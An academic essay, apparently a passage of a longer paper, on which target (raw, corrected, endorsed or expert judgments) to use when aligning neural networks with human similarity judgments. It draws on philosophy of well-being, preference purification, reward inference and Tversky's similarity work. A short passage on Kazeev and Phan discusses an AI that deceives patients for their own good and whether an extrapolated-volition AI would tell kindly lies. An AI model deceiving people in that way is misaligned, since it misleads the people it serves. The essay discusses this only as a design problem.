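The five answers are logically consistent, and a conflict appears only when she explains them. No pair of animals occurs twice, so some similarity structure fits all five, and a flexible enough network could learn it.

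She says she put the dolphin with the dog and the bat with the mouse because they are related, and the penguin with the sparrow because both are birds. The researchers state her principle as "animals are alike if they are closely related". This fits her answers for the dolphin, the bat and the penguin, but it puts the whale with the cow, contrary to her answer. Suppose shape and habitat have weight $a$ and family has weight $b$. Her whale answer requires $a > b$ and her dolphin answer requires $b > a$, so no choice of weights produces both. After thinking it over, she decides that her whale answer was wrong and puts the whale with the cow. She had pictured the animal from outside and gone by its shape, which is the kind of explanation Rawls hoped for.

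The researchers then tell her that crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards, so her principle now groups the crocodile with the sparrow. This time she keeps her judgment, because a vet would house a crocodile more like a lizard, and changes the principle to "animals are alike if their bodies work alike", meaning how they breathe, whether they keep themselves warm, and whether they feed their young on milk. The crocodile matches the lizard on all three and the sparrow on two. The whale matches the cow on all three, and her other answers also fit the new principle. She has now changed one answer and one principle, and no conflicts remain.

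### Where reflection can go wrong

A second volunteer with the same five answers might move the whale as she did but respond differently to the news about crocodiles. He keeps the principle about ancestry, groups the crocodile with the sparrow, and also ends without conflicts. The purpose doesn't clearly favor either answer. A crocodile's heart has four chambers like a bird's, while a lizard's has three, so his answer would serve a cardiologist better. The two volunteers agree on four of the five triplets. If researchers pool their endorsed judgments, the target will place the crocodile equally close to the lizard and the sparrow, which neither volunteer believes.

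The procedure can also end without changing any judgments. A third volunteer might pair the whale with the shark, the dolphin with the tuna, the bat with the sparrow, the penguin with the seal and the crocodile with the lizard. The rule "Animals are alike if they live and move alike" fits all five pairs, so he has no conflicts to resolve, even though his grouping is the least useful one for a vet. People who consistently group skin lesions by pigment would be in the same position. To get any further, they would need someone to tell them what pigment fails to predict, because looking for conflicts would not reveal it. A person can also stop early by adding exceptions. "Bodies that work alike, except for whales" fits the first volunteer's original answers on the whale, the dolphin, the bat and the penguin perfectly. Rawls's demand for few principles counts against this rule, but somebody has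 to decide how many exceptions are too many.

Researchers can most easily steer the outcome through how they word the conflicts. For the whale and dolphin answers, a researcher might say, "You put the dolphin with the dog because it breathes air and suckles its young. Doesn't the whale do that?" The volunteer will probably move the whale to the cow. Or the researcher might say, "You put the whale with the shark because it is streamlined and lives in the sea. Isn't the dolphin like that?" Now she may move the dolphin to the tuna. Both questions are fair, and both remove the conflict. Researchers could put each version to a random half of the volunteers and compare the results. If they differ a lot, the target depends on the researchers' framing as much as on the volunteers' reflection. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, sees a related weakness in Rawls's own use of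 the method, calling Rawls's results more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed.

How much people would revise their similarity judgments is an empirical question. In a close case, a 2026 experiment on skin lesions, Jacoby and Kellman report in their title that learning the categories changes perceived similarity, so new information can change these judgments. But a student may see the lesions differently after training without thinking that the earlier ratings were mistaken, so a changed rating isn't necessarily an endorsed one. Measuring what a network would gain from the changed ratings would require training two copies of it, one on the ratings from before the learning and one on those from after.

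### Replacing the judgments with axioms

Reflective equilibrium lets judgments and principles correct each other. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, would give principles the larger role. They define alignment as any process that changes a model's parameters based on the distance between the model and some target. Alignment is empirical if the target consists of observed human behaviour, and prescriptive if the target comes from axioms stated in advance. They argue against empirical alignment before deployment because it builds the biases of the observed people into the model, where those biases are hard to separate from everything else the model has learned. Their objection applies to fitting a network to raw triplets before deployment.

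Part of Rodemann and colleagues' argument concerns statistical biases that more data would not remove, such as those from drawing participants from the wrong population or losing people who refuse to take part. They count the assumptions behind statistical corrections as prescriptive elements that researchers should state openly. By that standard, correcting ratings for the influence of the previous trial is already partly prescriptive, and the line between the two kinds of target is blurrier than their names suggest. Rodemann and colleagues also say that axioms can make use of observations.

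The other part of Rodemann and colleagues' argument is that people are fairly good at choosing rational axioms and rather bad at acting on them. Their main example is transitivity. If someone prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, they should prefer $x$ to $z$. A person whose preferences run in a circle could pay a little for each swap from $z$ to $y$, $y$ to $x$ and $x$ back to $z$, and end up poorer with the option they started with. Rodemann and colleagues cite several experiments in which people violate transitivity although they accept it as a rule, especially when there are many options. They attribute this to people losing track, and conclude that a system trained on such choices would imitate the confusion instead of serving the person's interests.

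This argument is persuasive for preferences but carries over only partly to similarity. Nobody can drain a person's money through circular similarity judgments, but such judgments would still be a sign that something had gone wrong. Suppose a volunteer says that the whale is closer to the shark than to the cow, the cow is closer to the whale than to the shark, and the shark is closer to the cow than to the whale. If similarity is the same in both directions, itself a disputed axiom, the three pairs form a circle in which each pair is more similar than the next.

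The rule that connects similarities to choices gives each pair a single number, and three numbers can't each be larger than the next in a cycle. A network trained on these three answers would therefore reach its lowest loss by making all three pairs equally similar. Training already imposes transitivity in this way, but reflection has a clear advantage here because it lets the volunteer decide which of the three answers to give up.

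Transitivity is also a weak test. Only two of the eight ways to answer the three questions are circular, so someone guessing at random passes three times out of four. Ranking whale and shark as the most similar pair, whale and cow second, and shark and cow last is transitive, but it includes the answer that the first volunteer withdrew.

Rodemann and colleagues describe a 2022 procedure by Jansen and colleagues that guarantees transitive results. After each answer, it infers everything that follows by transitivity and never asks about those comparisons. This saves questions, which matters when the judge is an expensive specialist, but it can also turn one mistake into more. Suppose a volunteer considers the whale and the cow the most similar pair, then the whale and the shark, then the shark and the cow. When asked whether the cow is closer to the shark or the whale, she presses the key for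 the shark by mistake. She then correctly answers that the whale is closer to the cow than to the shark. From these two answers, the procedure infers that the shark is closer to the cow than to the whale, which she doesn't believe. If it had asked her, her answer would have contradicted the other two and exposed the mistake. Instead, it records two wrong judgments that are consistent with her correct one.

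Rodemann and colleagues' evidence for prescriptive targets comes from language models. They compared two decoding strategies (rules for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities) on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. DoubleExp scored better on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles samples of human writing (87.16 against 82.82). Contrastive search scored better on QText, which combines coherence with variety (89.68 against 82.22). Human evaluators preferred contrastive search, 66% to 34% on coherence and 59% to 41% on fluency.

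That is a fair illustration of the gap between what people produce and what they approve of, but it is thin support for axioms in general. With two strategies, a metric chosen by coin toss would have picked the evaluators' favourite half the time. The evaluators' choices are also observed human behaviour, the kind of evidence that Rodemann and colleagues warn against. They also cite a 2024 finding by Kirk and colleagues that the preferences people show in conversation with language models differ from those they stated beforehand in a survey. But people may have learned something during the conversations, and the finding doesn't show which preferences they would endorse.

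People are probably better at choosing formal rules, such as transitivity, than at following them. There is less reason to expect this of rules with content, such as the rule that related animals are alike. The first volunteer readily accepted that rule until she saw what it implied about the crocodile. If the researchers had fixed it as an axiom at the start, she would have had no chance to reject it. Rodemann and colleagues also acknowledge that fitting observed behaviour may work better when good prediction is the only goal. The improvements that Muttenthaler and colleagues obtained from THINGS did come from observed answers.

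They also point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games and surpassed the earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from them. The rules of Go determine who wins, so the program had a standard of success without human judgment. A biopsy can provide such a standard for skin lesions. For the crocodile, someone first has to decide whether its heart or its heating needs matter more to the vet.

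## What theories of idealized preference imply for the choice of target

The volunteer who moved the whale from the shark to the cow replaced one of her answers with one she thought better. Philosophers have long argued about whether the desires people form in this way, after learning the facts, have more authority than the ones they started with. Their arguments concern what is good for a person, but most also apply to similarity, though some apply only to certain kinds of similarity question.

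### Wants under better conditions

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends subjectivism about well-being, the view that having the right sort of desire for something makes it good for a person, rather than merely indicating that it is. The simplest version would count every desire a person actually has, but Sobel gives two cases against it. People can want what won't benefit them, as when a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, though they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. They can also fail to want what would benefit them, as when someone who would love pineapple doesn't want it because they have never tasted it.

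Most subjectivists have therefore tied a person's good to what she would want if she were better informed. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two experiences is the one that people fully acquainted with both prefer. Later versions idealize the person in different ways. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. A man who has avoided all dogs since one bit him might lose the aversion if he fully took in how seldom dogs bite. The economist John Harsanyi distinguishes the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true preferences", which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing.

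Harsanyi also gives no moral weight to antisocial preferences such as envy and malice. This is a different kind of correction, since a fully informed person might still be envious.

Peter Railton changed the ideal person's role to that of an adviser. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) summarizes his view as holding that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The change matters because information alters a person's needs. A tourist who knew everything about a city would not need a guidebook, but she would want her ignorant self to want one.

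Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extends the idea from one person to humanity and proposes the result as the goal of a very powerful AI. In his introductory example, you choose box A because you think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense you want box B. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree, which is what "coherent" refers to.

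### The counterparts in similarity

Each of these ideas has a rough counterpart among the alignment targets.

| A person's good | Similarity |
|---|---|
| What she actually wants | Raw judgment |
| What she would want if informed | Corrected judgment |
| What a fully informed adviser would want for her | Expert judgment |
| Extrapolated wishes on which people agree | Endorsed judgments that volunteers share |

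Researchers can estimate a corrected judgment without anyone making it, but a person has to make an endorsed judgment. Endorsed judgments are therefore closer to Brandt's procedure, which a person could at least start.

The comparison between adviser and expert is looser, because Railton's adviser is a better-informed version of the person being advised and cares about that person's good, whereas a dermatologist is someone else with her own habits and purposes. The closest match to the adviser would be the kind of expert the original judge would have become by training for the network's task.

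Shemmer argues that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to me. Suppose a dermatologist groups some lesions by fine blood vessels that are invisible at the resolution of the network's images. The images don't show the basis for her answers on those triplets, so fitting them will push the network towards features that match only by accident. It would be better to leave those triplets out, even though her answers are correct. The best target for a limited network may therefore differ from the expert's own similarity structure, just as what my informed self wants for itself differs from what it wants me to want.

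### Too much for one mind

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of his examples, which he recalls in the 2009 article, concerns first kisses. To compare all the first kisses a person might have, her ideal version would need an accurate impression of each. But after the first few, she can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anyone would.

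Comparing possible lives is difficult for reasons beyond limited memory. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between a secular and a religious life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Each path would make the chooser a different person, with different loves and hates, and it is unclear which person's reactions should count in the comparison. If the ideal chooser samples the lives one after another, the first may affect how she sees the second, so reversing the order could reverse her preference. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related complaint that the limitations idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

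Sobel still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being, though he concedes that serious criticisms remain. His 2009 article also gives an example where the problem of order is manageable. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a careful tester would clean the person's palate between flavours, keep their hunger constant and vary the order of tasting. These steps work because the effect of one spoonful wears off.

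Similarity judgments are mostly like the ice cream example. One person working nonstop at three seconds per triplet would need about a century to judge all 1.06 billion possible triplets in THINGS, but researchers can divide the work because each triplet requires knowledge of only three objects. A person judging lesions can also see them in several orders, and the effect of the previous trial is small enough to average out.

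Learning, by contrast, doesn't wear off. The students in Jacoby and Kellman's experiment saw skin lesions differently after learning the diagnoses, and they could not have gone back to seeing them as before. Students who learned one group of diagnoses first might end up with a different similarity structure from students who learned them last, and then researchers would have no single informed judgment to aim at. Unlike philosophers comparing whole lives, researchers could test this by assigning the order at random. If the two groups did differ, biopsies could show whose judgments were more useful for diagnosis, but there would be no comparable test for judgments of everyday objects.

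Rosati's problem applies fully to a network that must serve every purpose, because its ideal judge would have to see a maple as a taxonomist and a gardener at once, and then decide how much weight each view should get.

### Why improve the judgments at all

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a different objection to subjectivism. Sobel reports Enoch's analogy with a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and a fresh battery would be no improvement. Subjectivists believe that desires make things good, so it isn't clear why they should prefer desires formed with better information. Counting actual desires leads to absurd results such as the doomed marriage, but Enoch suspects that subjectivists who count idealized desires instead have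 adjusted their theory to match a standard of goodness they claim not to have.

Sobel answers that the independent fact for the information to capture is what the option would be like, not whether it is good. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, and that marriage isn't available. A desire that would survive an accurate picture of its object is more truly a desire for that object. This seems to me a good reply as far as it goes, and Enoch himself exempts subjectivists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's 1994 paper, expresses uncertainty about how relevant Enoch's objection is to Yudkowsky's proposal. It may not be very relevant, since somebody could recommend extrapolated wishes as a sensible goal for an AI without claiming that they make anything good.

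The objection does not apply to skin lesions, because whether a lesion is a melanoma does not depend on how people compare it with other lesions. Untrained judgments can therefore be inaccurate, and training is justified because it makes them more accurate.

The objection has more force for the person who was shown a prune, nail polish and a diskette. If only people's sense of similarity makes one pairing right, a researcher needs some other reason to correct the answer. Sobel's reply provides a limited one. Someone who mistakes the prune for a stone hasn't judged the prune, so it makes sense to add captions, use clearer photographs and allow more time. But this doesn't justify giving colour less weight than shape for a participant who saw both accurately. That correction requires a purpose for which shape matters more.

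Keeping whichever correction raises the network's accuracy on later tasks is a reasonable way to build a classifier, but it makes those tasks the standard and the human judgments only a means of meeting it. Researchers who choose a correction this way can't also offer the higher accuracy as evidence that they have found what people really consider similar.

### An error-free chooser inside

Economists have their own version of idealization, called preference purification, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticize in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. Economists who purify preferences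 treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preference the person would have acted on without them.

Their methods closely resemble the corrections that researchers apply to similarity judgments. Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices that people made when their attention or information processing was impaired, much as Hebart and colleagues discarded answers that came too fast. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. They fit a model of choice that includes psychological biases, set the biases to neutral values, and let the physician use the corrected model. Estimating annotators' preference for the first story and then setting it to zero would be the same kind of correction.

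Infante and colleagues test this method on the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Many people take the first option in choice 1 and the second in choice 2. This combination violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. If $u$ is the utility of $500,000, $v$ is the utility of $2,500,000, and winning nothing has utility zero, then the first answer requires $u > 0.10v + 0.89u$, which simplifies to $0.11u > 0.10v$. The second requires the opposite, $0.10v > 0.11u$.

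Bleichrodt and colleagues' model explains the pattern by replacing each probability $p$ with a decision weight $w(p)$. The pattern can occur if $w$ drops sufficiently more from $p = 1.00$ to $p = 0.99$ than from $p = 0.11$ to $p = 0.10$, so that losing certainty matters more than losing one percentage point from a low probability. Purification replaces $w(p)$ with $p$, so one of the two answers must change. Infante and colleagues ask where the error was. The respondents knew the probabilities because the question stated them. They chose as if they had false beliefs, but nothing suggests that they did.

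The deeper worry is that there may be no purified preference to find. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact, and call him SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination towards the one displayed more prominently. He could adopt a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but he would be inventing it, so we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

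One reply, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural from structural rationality and argues that an account based on the structural kind can keep the idea of purification without assuming a rational agent inside the person. Roughly, a person is structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, however she reached them. This account avoids the doubtful psychology, but it doesn't help with Joe, since a fixed preference for cake would be just as coherent as a fixed preference for fruit.

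Infante and colleagues suggest the more modest description "regularisation". For example, an economist modelling where unemployed people live must assign each person one home address, although some have two and some have none. The economist makes a somewhat arbitrary choice to fit the data to the model and doesn't claim to have found anyone's true home.

Their criticism also applies well to similarity questions with no outside answer. Suppose two stories resemble an anchor story equally, and 58% of annotators pick whichever comes first. If half the annotators see each order, the votes split evenly and the corrected judgment is a tie. But a model that assumes one of the two stories is right, as the organisers' model in the story competition does, does not allow for a tie. A label favouring either story would be invented, like SuperReasoner's preference. Such a case is plausible, given the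 ambiguous stories in that competition.

Training can accommodate ties, because the softmax loss accepts targets that divide shares among several answers as well as single answers. A similarity space that assigns one number to every pair of objects is already a regularisation of participants' judgments, and it can be a useful target even if it doesn't represent anything in their minds.

### When a fact settles the answer

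Infante and colleagues accept that mistakes are easy to define in one kind of case. Some energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It is fair to call this an error because the ranking by price doesn't depend on what the customer thinks, whereas the mug and cake examples have no such ranking.

The main difference between similarity and a person's good, as subjectivists understand it, is that some similarity questions have a standard independent of the person's attitudes. When the purpose is to diagnose skin lesions, biopsies provide an objective standard for ranking answers, and idealizing a judgment means bringing it closer to the facts. Researchers can then compare corrections by how well they predict biopsy results. Even unanimous agreement among ideal judges would not settle the question if biopsies showed they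 were wrong, and experts would keep their authority only while they predicted the results better than other judges.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why theories of well-being can't simply copy this. The idea that a person's good depends on something in her is appealing, because otherwise she might ask why she should take an interest in it. A patient can care whether her lesion is a melanoma without the diagnosis depending on her in that way.

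Even biopsy results determine only part of a similarity structure. Suppose that lesions with the same diagnosis should lie closer together than lesions with different diagnoses. In a collection that is half benign and half malignant, a quarter of random triplets contain three lesions of the same class, so the biopsies give no reason to place any pair closer. If only one lesion in ten is malignant, this is true of about 73% of triplets. More detailed diagnoses would settle more triplets but not all, because they would miss, for example, the differences that the Chicago radiologists saw between lesions equally likely to be cancer. A target for one disease can therefore contain some questions that resemble the tariffs and many that resemble the mug.

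### Two recent positions on AI

The same division runs through current arguments about what AI systems should align with. Most developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that alignment means matching preferences. They argue that AI systems should instead meet standards appropriate to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For a network that sorts lesions, this means asking patients, doctors and regulators what a diagnostic aid should do, and deriving the similarity structure from their answer rather than from anyone's sense of resemblance alone.

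Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that preferences are the wrong target but don't trust negotiation either, because parties who hold harmful values might write those values into the agreement. They propose a fixed floor beneath all adaptation to users and cultures. Each part of it has a check other than people's approval:

| Part of the floor | What it answers to |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Reality, through calibration tests and forecasting scores |
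| Competence | Results named in advance, such as whether a business survives |
| Honesty | The model's own probabilities, compared with the confidence it expresses |
| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and impersonally |

Competence is the objective, and the other three are constraints that an AI may not sacrifice for it. Kazeev and Phan argue that otherwise a system that optimized results would learn to deceive people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. They accept some compromise in borderline cases, so a model may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial.

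Above the floor, they would let AI systems adapt to the user. Language, date formats and assumptions about the legal system should follow the user, and so should advice on matters where neither side is straightforwardly correct, such as individualism versus collectivism.

Kazeev and Phan's evidence that preferences make a poor target comes mostly from surveys and research on flattery by language models. They cite a European Commission survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. A system that adapted to that view would help people use connections and so keep the practice alive. The example illustrates the danger fairly well, though people can agree that bribery is easy without approving of it. Kazeev and Phan present no experiment comparing a model trained to their floor with one trained on preferences.

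Kazeev and Phan list six objections. One is commercial: companies that refuse to please users may lose them to companies that don't. They answer that developers who train on approval already treat the resulting flattery as a defect. That shows the developers see flattery as a problem, but it hardly shows that customers will pay to avoid it. Another objection is that aggregated preferences have a democratic legitimacy that principles lack. They reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that in practice the preferences come from whichever annotators a company could afford. Two more objections concern compliance with regulation and Kazeev and Phan's reliance on institutions to explain why societies fail.

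The fifth is that the floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence of it belongs to a tradition, but argue that accuracy differs from, say, views on gender roles because a claim about vaccination rates can be false whatever a population believes. This is the same point as in the tariff and mug examples, and I think it is their best argument. It is weaker for competence, because somebody has to choose which result counts. They admit this, and leave the choice to the user's goal or, where people dispute the goal, to the adaptable part.

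The last objection is that Yudkowsky's proposal already moves from actual to idealized wants. Kazeev and Phan answer that it still makes humanity's wishes the standard of correctness, and that nobody can yet carry out the extrapolation. If idealized people approved of kindly lies, his AI would tell such lies, while theirs would refuse. But they also defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which sounds like an idealized preference. Enoch could ask whether the floor rests on that preference or on a standard independent of it. They answer that they don't need a theory of ultimate goals, because accuracy, honesty and predictable rules are means to almost any goal. That works for most cases, but it fails for a goal that a kindly lie would serve better.

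Their floor suggests a comparable rule for a similarity target, which is to correct the answers that an outside benchmark contradicts and leave the others to the people the network will serve. For a vet, the rule would group the whale with the cow, but it would not change the answers about the prune and the nail polish. It works only when researchers know which benchmark applies. People's answers alone don't reveal this, because the same pattern of choices can come from an unusual preference or from an ordinary preference and a mistake.

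## Deciding which departures count as errors

Correcting human judgments always requires distinguishing mistaken answers from merely unusual ones. The answers alone do not provide enough information to make that distinction. This can be proved for preferences, and most of the proof also applies to similarity judgments.

### Two answers, three explanations

Suppose a judge compares photographs of a dark melanoma, a pale melanoma, a dark sun spot and a pale sun spot. She says the dark melanoma is more like the dark sun spot than like the pale melanoma, and the pale sun spot is more like the pale melanoma than like the dark sun spot.

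Let $s(i,j)$ be the underlying similarity of two lesions and $d(i,j)$ the distortion, so that her answers depend on

$$o(i,j) = s(i,j) + d(i,j).$$

At least three explanations fit what she said.

| Explanation | Similarity $s$ | Distortion $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| She judges by shade, correctly | 1 for a shared shade | None |
| She should judge by diagnosis but can only see shade | 1 for a shared diagnosis | −1 for a shared diagnosis, +1 for a shared shade |
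| Lesions of different shades are the similar ones, and she answers backwards | −1 for a shared shade | +2 for a shared shade |

Under all three explanations, $o$ is 1 for two lesions of the same shade and 0 for any other pair, so the softmax rule gives each of her choices a probability of 73%. But a researcher who believes the first explanation will leave both answers alone, while one who believes either of the others will reverse them. More judges or more triplets would not help decide between the explanations, because they give the same $o$ for every pair. In fact, any similarity structure $s$ fits if the distortion is set to $d = o - s$.

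Some earlier corrections avoided this problem because researchers could vary the suspected source of error separately. For example, they could swap the order of two stories without changing the stories, and if the answers changed, the order must have had an effect. Shade, however, is a property of the lesion itself, so recolouring the photograph changes the similarity if the first explanation is true and the distortion if the second is true.

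### The result for preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a similar result about what people want. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and represents all the person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who can predict everything the person does knows only $p(R)$. Any reward function could be the true one, because some planner ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour.

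The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They consider three absurd explanations of a person's behavior: that the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit, that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, and that they are perfectly irrational and want the opposite.

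Each of these three absurd explanations is at most a few lines of code longer than the simplest explanation. The shortest program that produces a pair $(p, R)$ fitting the behaviour can be extended to apply $p$ to $R$, which gives the behaviour, and a few more lines turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

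Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable, which can't be learned from observation. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

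Any behaviour can be reconciled with any goal by assuming the right errors, and any similarity judgments $o$ can be reconciled with any standard $s$ in the same way, by setting $d = o - s$. The argument about simplicity also applies to similarity, but its result is less absurd. For goals, a simple explanation is that people want exactly what they do, which would mean that everyone who fails an exam wanted to fail it. For similarity, the corresponding explanation is that a judge's raw answers are all correct. It is not absurd to say that a prune is similar to nail polish for someone who pairs them. Preferring simple explanations would therefore favour raw judgments, and a researcher who wants to correct them needs some other reason.

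Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusions about harm do not carry over to networks trained on similarity judgments. They point out that, whatever an AI does on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. That harm depends on the AI acting to maximize a reward, whereas a network with a poor similarity target mostly gives wrong labels, which somebody can check. Their observer also sees only behaviour, but researchers studying lesions can look at biopsies too. If the purpose is diagnosis, the biopsies support the second explanation over the first.

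### What a few assumptions can do

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions make the problem solvable. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations, and also either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

The researchers simulated twelve agents moving around small grids in which some squares carried rewards. Six were fully rational or had a specific bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. The other six were the same agents with random noise in their choices. A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards from the agent's moves. They measured how much of the available reward a planner would collect if it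 relied on the inferred rewards.

| How the method modelled the agent | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a near-rational model | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the learner started with some extra information. Shah and colleagues stress that learning also has a drawback. For the perfectly rational agent, the learned models recovered about 87% of the reward, while an exact planning model recovered 98.1%. But the exact model recovered only 8.7% when that agent's choices were noisy, and 71.9% on average, so its advantage depended on its assumptions being right. The agents were simulated and acted in small grids,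 so this is fairly weak evidence about people.

For similarity judgments, biopsy results could play the role of known goals. Researchers could learn how judges' answers depart from the diagnoses on biopsied lesions, then apply the same correction to lesions without biopsies. This requires judges to make the same kind of error on both sets. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases for different tasks, so a correction for shade learned on lesions probably shouldn't be applied to dogs and wolves.

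The assumption that judges are nearly right rules out the judge who answers backwards, and Dawid and Skene's method needs a similar assumption. But assuming that judges are nearly right would also favour the first explanation of the lesion answers over the second, because the judge makes no mistakes in the first. If this were the only assumption used, her confusion about shade would remain in the target.

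### North Korea and China

The order of two stories on a screen is clearly an irrelevant influence, but the order of two countries in a question is harder to classify. Tversky reports in *Features of Similarity* that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Tversky and Gati (1978) had two groups rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between groups, and found higher ratings when the question compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one.

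Tversky explains this with his contrast model, which describes each item as a set of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of items $a$ and $b$, then

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A),$$

where $f$ measures how much a set of features matters. Shared features raise the similarity of $a$ to $b$, and the features that only one of them has lower it. Suppose people know five features that the two countries share, three that only North Korea has and eight that only China has, all of equal importance. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the similarity of North Korea to China is $5 - 1.5 - 1.6 = 1.9$, and that of China to North Korea is $5 - 4 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The direction matters because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the features of the country named first count for more.

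*Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests another explanation. Someone who reads "North Korea" first may think of political system, culture and location, which the two countries largely share, while someone who reads "China" first may think of size and economy, on which they differ a lot. In that case people are answering a slightly different question in each order, and neither answer is a mistake.

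The distance, dot product and angle between two representations are the same in both directions, so a network that compares items by any of these must give both questions the same answer. If researchers asked each question equally often and fitted the average, the values 1.9 and 0.4 would both become 1.15.

Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Tversky, adapting an example from William James, points out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) notes that similarity measured by angle obeys a comparable rule. If Cuba is 20 degrees from both Jamaica and Russia, then Jamaica and Russia can be at most 40 degrees apart,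 which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.77.

Violations of the triangle inequality are hard to prove from people's similarity judgments. If their answers suggest distances of 1, 1 and 5, the inequality fails because 5 is more than 1 + 1. But adding 3 to each distance gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy the inequality and keep the same order. According to *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (2013), Tversky and Gati therefore assumed in a later study that distances add up along a line, and then found statistically significant violations.

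The odd-one-out answers in THINGS can't reveal violations of the triangle inequality, since adding a constant to every similarity leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A constant that removes the violations also makes all distances more nearly equal, and 1,854 equally distant points need 1,853 dimensions. A network with fewer dimensions will probably place Jamaica and Russia too close together, or Cuba too far from one of them.

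Odd-one-out answers also have no direction, because the person keeps a pair without naming either item first, whereas answers to triplets with a reference item do. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) models a person answering such a triplet as estimating how different each option is from the reference and then comparing the two estimates. If the estimates depend on which item is the reference, three circular answers about the whale, the shark and the cow can all be sincere and consistent.

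There is no strong reason to treat symmetry in similarity judgments as a rule people ought to follow. Transitivity of preferences, by contrast, is usually defended as a principle of rational choice. Tversky says the axioms of his own theory of similarity describe how people judge and are not meant as norms. Someone whose judgments are asymmetric breaks a rule of geometry but isn't obviously reasoning badly.

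### Whether the asymmetry carries information

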